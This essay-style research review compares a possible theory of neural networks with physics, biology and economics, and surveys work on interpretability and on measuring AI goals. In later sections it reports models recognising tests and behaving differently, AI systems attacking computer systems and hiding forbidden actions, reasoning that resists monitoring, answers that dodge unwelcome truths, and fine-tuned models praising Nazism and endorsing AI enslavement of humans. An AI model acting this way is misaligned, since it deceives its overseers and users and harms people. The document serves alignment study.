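Debreu defended the axiomatic approach. In *Theory of Value* (1959) he kept the mathematics separate from its interpretation, so that a proof would stay valid when economists gave its terms a new meaning. For example, we can treat an umbrella on Friday if it rains and an umbrella on Friday if it is dry as different goods. The theorems about markets without uncertainty then apply to uncertain ones without new proofs. In a December 1990 address to the American Economic Association, Debreu added that physicists can tolerate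 gaps in their logic because experiments will expose their mistakes, while economists have no such secure basis and must reason strictly. This is a good reason to avoid contradictions, but strict reasoning cannot replace the missing experiments. Debreu's theorem on market demand shows how little follows from individual rationality alone.

### Learning the answer from examples

Learned statistical models may be the mathematics biologists were missing, at least for prediction. In a 2020 competition, teams predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold, a learned model, had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

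AlphaFold uses evidence from evolution. If two units of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. By comparing the same protein in many species, the program can infer which units are probably close together. Gromov calls the step from sequence to shape "black box magic", but says that the biological specificity of proteins made it possible to learn. So evolutionary history hinders a compact law of folding, but it also supplies data for predicting the shape.

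Since 2022, researchers have also used learned programs on the reverse problem, designing sequences that should fold into a desired shape, and laboratory tests have confirmed many of these designs. This does not refute Borovik, because many sequences fold into nearly the same shape and a designer needs only one. But it shows that a step can be reversed in practice without a theory of how to reverse it.

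Hurricane forecasting is a stronger test, because meteorologists already know the laws of moving air and heat. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its data is on a 28-kilometre grid, much coarser than the grids specialised models use to forecast a storm's strength, and nobody fully understands why such a coarse grid is enough.

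*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. It predicted storm strength only about as well as they did, and its forecasts varied more from one run to the next. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

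Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the season (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*), and much of the evidence therefore comes from the Pacific. WPLG Local 10 reports that the European weather centre's AI model was worse at forecasting storm strength than a simple average of past storms. Learned weather models also still depend on physics, because meteorologists use physical equations to turn scattered observations into the complete maps the models learn from. Even so, the best forecast of a hurricane's path now often comes from a model that was not given the equations of motion.

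### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has also discovered a law, using a case where the law is known. They simulated planets in ten million solar systems with Newton's mechanics and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, the network's squared errors were less than 0.01 per cent of the variance in the positions.

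Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they repeated this with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

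Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two:

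r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is a short time step, and a is the acceleration due to the Sun's gravity, which depends only on where the planet is now.

When the network could use only the last two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force off its internal activity almost perfectly. When it could use a hundred, they could read off the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The network with a hundred positions had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's explanation. It also predicted better than the Newtonian version, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accurate prediction favoured the less general description.

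*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model trained on simulated orbits recovered Kepler's rule that the frequency of an orbit falls as the 3/2 power of its size, with a fitted exponent of 1.4991. But the researchers already knew which rule to look for, and the rule recovered was again Kepler's rather than Newton's.

Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a compact law exists, or that a model has found one. Predictions can still be accurate without such a law if there are many similar cases to learn from. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures. Economic forecasters have far fewer recessions to learn from, and the relations in their data can change when policy changes.

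A compact law is most useful where there are no examples to learn from. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate the position of an unknown planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Someone who had only fitted ellipses to the known planets could not have calculated that position from the irregularities.

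## Which features do trained neural networks share with each science?

In one respect, the network that learned to predict orbits without finding Newton's law is easier to study than a planet. Researchers can read each of its 109 million weights. They can also copy the network and change one weight in the copy, or repeat the training with the same starting weights and examples and get essentially the same result. By contrast, bacteria regrown from one of Lenski's frozen samples will develop different mutations, and nobody can rerun 2008 with a different interest rate. Simon and colleagues think few fast-moving fields let researchers observe and control their subject so completely.

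Complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding, as Jonas and Kording found when they studied a microprocessor. Researchers still need a description of a neural network that is simpler than a list of its weights.

### Swapping units

Networks have a great many symmetries. Take a network with a single layer of n units between its input x and its output:

f(x) = a₁s(w₁·x) + a₂s(w₂·x) + … + aₙs(wₙ·x)

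Here wᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, and aᵢ is the weight leading from it to the output. The function s is the same for every unit. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we swap units 1 and 2 along with their weights, the first two terms trade places and the sum stays the same. The n units have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so ten units give 3,628,800 settings of the weights that compute the same function, and a hundred units give about 10¹⁵⁸.

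This symmetry is a redundancy in how we describe the network, like the freedom to write a shopping list in any order. Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a network of this form with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Each of those networks has the n! equivalent settings, so the symmetry doesn't rule out any behaviour. In physics, by contrast, the symmetries of time, place and direction rule out most candidate laws. The units also aren't interchangeable in the way that electrons are, because exchanging only the incoming weights of two units usually changes the output.

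Another redundancy does affect training. Consider two weights in a row, a and b, so that the output is abx. Doubling a and halving b changes nothing, so the loss L depends only on the product ab. If the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −bL′(ab) and db/dt = −aL′(ab)

where L′ is the slope of the loss. Then

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2abL′ + 2abL′ = 0

As in Noether's theorem, a continuous symmetry produces a conserved quantity, here a² − b². Suppose training starts with weights a = 4 and b = 1, and the best product ab is 56. Training will end at 8 and 7, because 8² − 7² equals 4² − 1². It won't end at 14 and 4, although those weights would work just as well. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in larger networks, where the random steps of ordinary training disturb them only weakly and predictably. But in this example the conserved quantity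 only determines which of many equally good pairs of weights the network ends up with.

Engineers can also build in a symmetry that does constrain behaviour. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it responds to a cat on the left much as it does to a cat on the right. Networks called transformers don't have this built-in rule, but Simon and colleagues report that they do about as well on images when given the same computing power, data and training methods.

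### A law for the average error

The nearest thing to a compact law in this field is the scaling law. For language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers find E, A, B and the two exponents by fitting the formula to many training runs.

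In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind obtained E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For DeepMind's model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. It gives a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly the same amount of computation to train. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it clearly outperformed Gopher.

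The fitted numbers are less certain than the predictions. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 and a value of B five times as large, but their version predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, within 2 per cent of the original figure. The models of cells were sloppy in the same way, since very different parameters gave nearly the same predictions.

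Kolmogorov derived his exponent for turbulence from the units alone. Nobody can yet derive the exponents in neural scaling laws this way. Simon and colleagues report that these exponents do not appear to be simple fractions and probably depend mostly on the data, with some influence from the network's design and training method. As of 2026, no theory reliably predicts them for realistic networks, although there has been some recent progress.

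A scaling law also predicts only an average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to zero. The model has mastered arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.002, about a ninth of the drop that doubling Chinchilla's weights would produce. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares AI development to industrial chemistry. Developers can choose the ingredients to reach a target loss, but unlike chemists they do not know exactly what properties the product will have. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well but produce different behavior in new situations. The scaling law does not distinguish between them, so it cannot predict a model's goals.

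Another regularity involves no fitted numbers. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A training step of size η changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Simon and colleagues write that theorists understand fairly well why it stops at this value, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

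### The same path to the answer

Mao and colleagues (2024), including Transtrum and Sethna, studied how networks' predictions change during training. They trained networks of many designs and sizes, with different training methods and starting weights, to sort small photographs into ten categories. A network's predictions for 50,000 photographs contain 450,000 independent probabilities, nine for each photograph, so we can treat the full set of predictions as one point in a 450,000-dimensional space.

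The points stayed close to a single surface with only a few dimensions, although they could have moved through this space in very different ways. The design of a network visibly affected its path, while the other choices made little difference. Larger networks followed similar paths to smaller ones but moved faster.

This is good evidence that the course of training does not depend on most details of the weights. But some agreement is unavoidable, because every network that learns the task ends up close to the correct answers. The result also covers predictions for only one set of photographs, and two networks that agree on those may still disagree about unfamiliar ones.

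Theorists also simplify networks the way physicists simplify a gas, by letting the number of units grow without limit and describing the whole population instead of each unit. The result depends on how they scale the network's output. Under one scaling, the units' responses hardly change during training, which makes the mathematics easy but means that the network learns no new features. Simon and colleagues report that another scaling, under which the units do learn features, led to a practical method for choosing the step size. Developers can find the best value on a small model and use it for a much larger one, where it remains nearly the best.

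### What training leaves behind

Training also resembles natural selection, in that both keep what works without requiring anyone to plan the result. Training is more directed, because the algorithm calculates which way to change every weight, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. But in both cases, the parts of the resulting system may have no clear boundaries.

One proposed reason for this in networks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is something in the input that the network responds to, such as a curve or the name of a city. Suppose two units have to represent three features. We can assign the features to three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

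v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is present, the activity of the units is (1, 0). To read off a feature, we multiply the activity by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. This gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for the three features. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, the activity is (1/2, √3/2) and the final readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so both features look half as strong as they are. The scheme therefore works well when features rarely occur together. Neither unit represents a single feature, since the first unit responds to all three.

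Researchers deal with this by training a second network to rewrite a model's activity as a longer list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the sum and another that found its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

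The Dallas experiment is strong evidence because the researchers changed an intermediate step and the answer changed as expected. But they estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of the mechanism.

Several popular methods for interpreting neural networks can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares this to a study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

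### Are the neurons already clean?

Superposition itself is now in dispute. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated things together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata, who helped discover the original examples and now works at the AI company Goodfire, blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. In a network with an improved design but the same size and training data, nearly all the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

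In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons. From preliminary checks of the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron responses have one main subject and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some neurons respond to mixtures that look arbitrary but have a historical explanation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A biologist would recognise this kind of explanation, because the neuron's present role makes sense only if one knows how it developed.

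testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises related work from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. But it is unclear whether these results hold for leading models whose designs are secret.

Other researchers are sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single subject. Even if the percentages are right, describing each of the more than a million neurons in a model like Qwen3-32B would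 produce something more like a catalogue of species than a compact law.

### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to have the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

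One reason is that developers may become less able to detect problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that investigators need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical.

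*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model turns a list of activity values into a text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the values from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The texts revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but did not write this down. Training does not directly reward a text for being true, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

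Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams had good access to large models and strong reasons to succeed, so their experience is evidence against expecting a full account in the near future. It doesn't prove that a full account is impossible, because both teams wanted results soon, and useful results may not require one. Doctors treat many diseases without a complete theory of the cell.

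### Will deep learning have its own physics?

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a physics of learning. Critics object that decades of research have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent and have given theorists new regularities to explain. They accept the critics' further point that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models, but answer that theories of particular parts, such as the choice of step size, are already useful.

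Simon and colleagues' reply to a third objection matters most for alignment. Some critics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights cannot describe it. Simon and colleagues agree that researchers need to study networks at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. They place a model's goals at the psychology level, the farthest from their own theory. They also accept that meanings are hard to put into mathematics. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel, which is why people train networks to do it. Their theory could therefore succeed completely without explaining a model's goals.

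Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to connect the weights with the kind of solution a network learns. It treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which each possible setting of the weights has a probability that changes as examples arrive. For the region around a solution u, after n examples,

−log Z(u) ≈ nL(u) + λ(u) log n

L(u) is the solution's average loss, and λ(u), the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Z(u) is proportional to the probability of the region, so the solution with the smaller total is more probable. In a classical statistical model, where every parameter has a distinct effect, λ is half the number of parameters. In a network, many changes to the weights don't affect the output, so λ is smaller.

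Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. After 1,000 examples, the totals are about 579 and 707, so the simple solution, with the lower total, is far more probable. The accurate solution becomes more probable after around 20,000 examples, and by 100,000 the totals are about 51,115 and 50,345. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution may be one the developers did not want, and that training could favour it for a while even if the data specified the intended behaviour perfectly.

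Most of the theory's results are about Bayesian inference, and ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable weights. The formula also describes what happens as the number of training examples grows while the number of weights stays fixed. Large models have billions of weights and may never be trained on enough examples for the formula to become accurate. Researchers have found the learning coefficient a useful guide to how structure develops in small networks, but this does not show that the formula holds for large ones.

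### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

A theory of networks would be more general if different networks learned the same internal concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks increasingly do, because they all learn about the same world. The theory of natural latents in research on agents is based on the same idea.

Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using about 1,000 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model represented most similarly, then counted how many of those pictures' captions were among the ten that the language model placed nearest to the original caption. Better language models matched the image models more closely. The highest scores were about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, which is far from complete agreement but well above the roughly 0.01 expected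 by chance.

As further evidence of convergence, Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different designs that can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. But they also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. The absolute temperature scale settled such disagreements between thermometers, but researchers who compare networks do not yet have a similar standard.

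The networks may agree because they learn from photographs people chose to take and texts people chose to write. Even perfect agreement would therefore not prove that the concepts come from nature rather than from those choices. This matters more for a theory meant to cover every possible intelligent system than for a theory of present AI systems, nearly all of which learn from such data.

### Physics, biology and economics compared

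Networks resemble economies in fewer ways. All the weights adjust to the same loss, somewhat as consumers respond to the same prices, so their individual differences do not necessarily cancel out. Engineers also write the rules of training, as economists wrote the rules of the spectrum auctions. Although publishing a theory about a network does not change its weights, a later network may learn from text that includes the theory, and text about a test can affect the behavior of a model that reads it.

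| Feature | Physics | Biology | Economics | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Rules out most candidate laws | Approximate, and depends on the question | Few, such as doubling all prices and incomes | Very many, but mostly redundancies of description |
| Separation of scales | The same few quantities describe many materials | Important combinations differ between systems | Differences between consumers need not cancel | Good for average loss, unproven for particular abilities |
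| Modularity | Common | Partial, and hard to detect | Partial, but spending links most markets | In dispute |
| Evolved complexity | Little | A great deal | Some, in customs and institutions | A great deal, left by training |
| Measurability | Different instruments agree closely | Good for countable things, harder for fitness | Good for prices, disputed for preferences | Exact for weights, disputed for features and similarity |
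| Repeatable experiments | Usually possible | Possible, but history affects the result | Rare for whole economies | Easy for small networks, expensive for the largest |
| Reflexivity | None | Through selection, without foresight | Strong | None in fixed weights, possible through text and retraining |

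## Are the goals of AI systems stable and measurable enough for theory?

An engineer can read every weight in a neural network but cannot tell from the weights what the network will try to achieve. Agent-level theories describe a system by its goals, so they need a way to measure goals from behaviour. Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether they agreed with each other, and researchers can test measures of goals the same way. If an AI system has a goal in the sense these theories need, different ways of measuring it should give roughly the same answer. The goal should also persist after training on something unrelated.

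### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure the preferences of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

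Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, following a bell curve with variance σ². The model then picks x over y with probability

P = N((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where N is the same bell-curve function as in the formula for options. Suppose every variance is 1/2, so that the square root is 1. If a model picks a parrot over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, the parrot's average utility is higher by 1. If it also picks the kayak over a horse 84 per cent of the time, it should pick the parrot over the horse about 98 per cent of the time. A model whose preferences went in a circle would fail this test.

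The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of the possible prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

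Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a ln(n) + b to the utility U of saving n lives in each country, then used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries in pairs, with two sets of possible answers. When all four possible answers favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others. When a fifth answer let it express no preference, it chose that answer for every pair, so all the countries ranked equally.

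This does not show which measurement is right. GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal while still leaning towards some countries. But a forced choice can also produce a clear ranking from a leaning too weak to affect anything else the model does. Several other instruments contradicted the water thermometer, but here researchers have only two measurements and need more to decide between them.

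Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

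In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the models which of two values matters more, and the other from their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The measure of agreement is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, which filtered out weak preferences. When the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them. This drop is partly an artefact, because some models then made so few definite choices that there was little left to rank.

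Better questions can reduce such disagreements, just as steam gave thermometer makers a steadier fixed point than boiling water. OpenAI's models had seemed to disagree about the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reworded the problem to remove a misleading framing and make a memorised answer harder to repeat. GPT-4o then chose to save the larger number 99 to 100 per cent of the time, and all four models tested agreed.

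### Do newer models act on their preferences?

Most of these results are about models from 2024 and 2025. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and made each model carry out the task it chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer circular preferences (the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67). The evidence is weaker for professional tasks. After excluding models that strongly favoured an option because of its position, the correlation across the remaining 13 was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

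Some preferences were the same across models. Most models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues' estimate implies that a model picks such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Developers have no obvious reason to train either tendency, so this is good evidence that language models have some stable preferences of their own.

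But a stable preference does not necessarily motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models compete at writing essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures, and told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country.

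Judges who did not know about the outcomes preferred texts written for an outcome the model liked over texts written for one it disliked 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after an instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better. The outcome did have some effect, since the models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. A person might also prefer one charity to another and write equally well for both, but a utility function that predicts only more choices of the same kind is much less useful to a theory than one that also predicts effort.

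Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred goals from medical decisions instead. A model read about a patient and answered that the patient was ill, was not ill, or that it would defer the decision. Let p be the probability of illness, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing an illness. Answering "ill" is better than answering "not ill" when

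(1 − p)F < pM

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing the illness does less expected harm when its probability, p, is above 1/5. The researchers asked for p separately, so they could infer which relative weights on the two errors best explained the decisions.

The inferred costs accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, while the costs the models reported accounted for only 24 to 58 per cent. Yamin and colleagues then added the model's own estimate of p to the question. An agent with fixed beliefs and goals should not change its decisions when told what it already believes. But the models gave a diagnosis more often, as if deferring had become more costly. In this format, the newly inferred costs accounted for every decision by GPT-5 at high reasoning. A model can therefore be fully consistent within one format and still seem to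 have a different goal in another.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly found that when six models judged flights, apartments and hotels for a user with described tastes, different types of question gave persistently different results.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and act differently, just as a factory may be cleaner on the day of an inspection. This resembles economics more than physics, because the effect depends on what the subject believes about the observer. Wang and colleagues argue that test recognition matters less in their experiments, because the models had to do the work they chose and there was no obviously right choice. This is reasonable for a choice between sorting words and inventing metaphors, but it would not apply to a test of whether a model will deceive its users, because the model can easily tell which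 answer the testers want.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently enough for us to describe the failures as the pursuit of a wrong goal. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all from variance. If a model alternates between 10 and 16, its average answer is 13, so its squared bias and variance are both 9. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from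 variance, which is 0, 1 and 1/2 in these examples.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These tasks also tend to be harder, but the pattern also appeared when a model answered the same question many times. Answers with longer reasoning were more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, although about equally accurate.

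Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but at least as inconsistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The result for longer reasoning is the opposite of what one would expect from a model with a slight but constant pull towards a wrong goal. Such a pull should outgrow the random errors over many steps, as the drift of the pollen grain does, and make failures more consistent.

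Inconsistent answers do not necessarily mean inconsistent goals. A student who badly wants to pass an exam may still guess differently each time on a question that is too hard. Incoherence is also only the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the error shrinks. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though the model has improved on both measures. Some variance is also easy to remove by averaging. Averaging nine independent answers divides the variance by nine and leaves the bias unchanged, though this does not work for irreversible actions.

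Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had clear correct answers. They expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing in training. The study is therefore evidence against assuming that every failure serves a hidden goal, but weak evidence about a very capable model trained on a flawed objective.

It also doesn't contradict the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. Choosing between two options, such as a parrot and a kayak, takes one step, while fixing a fault in a large program takes many. A single utility function may describe how a model chooses between given options better than how it behaves during a long task.

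### Insecure code and villains

Goals can also change when developers train a model on something that seems unrelated. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave harmful advice, praised Nazi ideology and said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

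Models did not change in this way when the training examples showed users asking for insecure code, for example to teach a class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intention the answers imply. Training on number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911, which another model had produced after being told to be evil, had a similar effect. This effect was strongest when the test questions had a format similar to the training examples.

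If one narrow change affects so many kinds of behaviour, a few internal variables may control them all, as temperature and magnetic field control a magnet near its critical point. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature that makes a model misaligned when artificially activated. The feature is normally most active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

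Other results fit the idea of a single control less well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering its internal activity towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46 per cent to between 75 and 79 per cent, well above the original model's 56 per cent. But 21 to 24 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, so honesty was only part of what had changed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

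The effect does not appear in every model either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it consistently after training on insecure code. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while preserving at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because coding skill kept improving as misalignment grew in the smaller model they examined. The two groups used different models and tests, so early stopping may work for only some models.

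The evidence looks more like biology than physics, even if a few variables account for most of the behavior. Too much of one hormone, made by the thyroid gland, speeds up the heart, causes weight loss and can make a person anxious. Doctors learned these effects by observing patients and could not have derived them from a short law. Similarly, researchers can use a persona feature to detect or suppress misalignment in a particular model, but they have to find it again in the next model and test what it affects.

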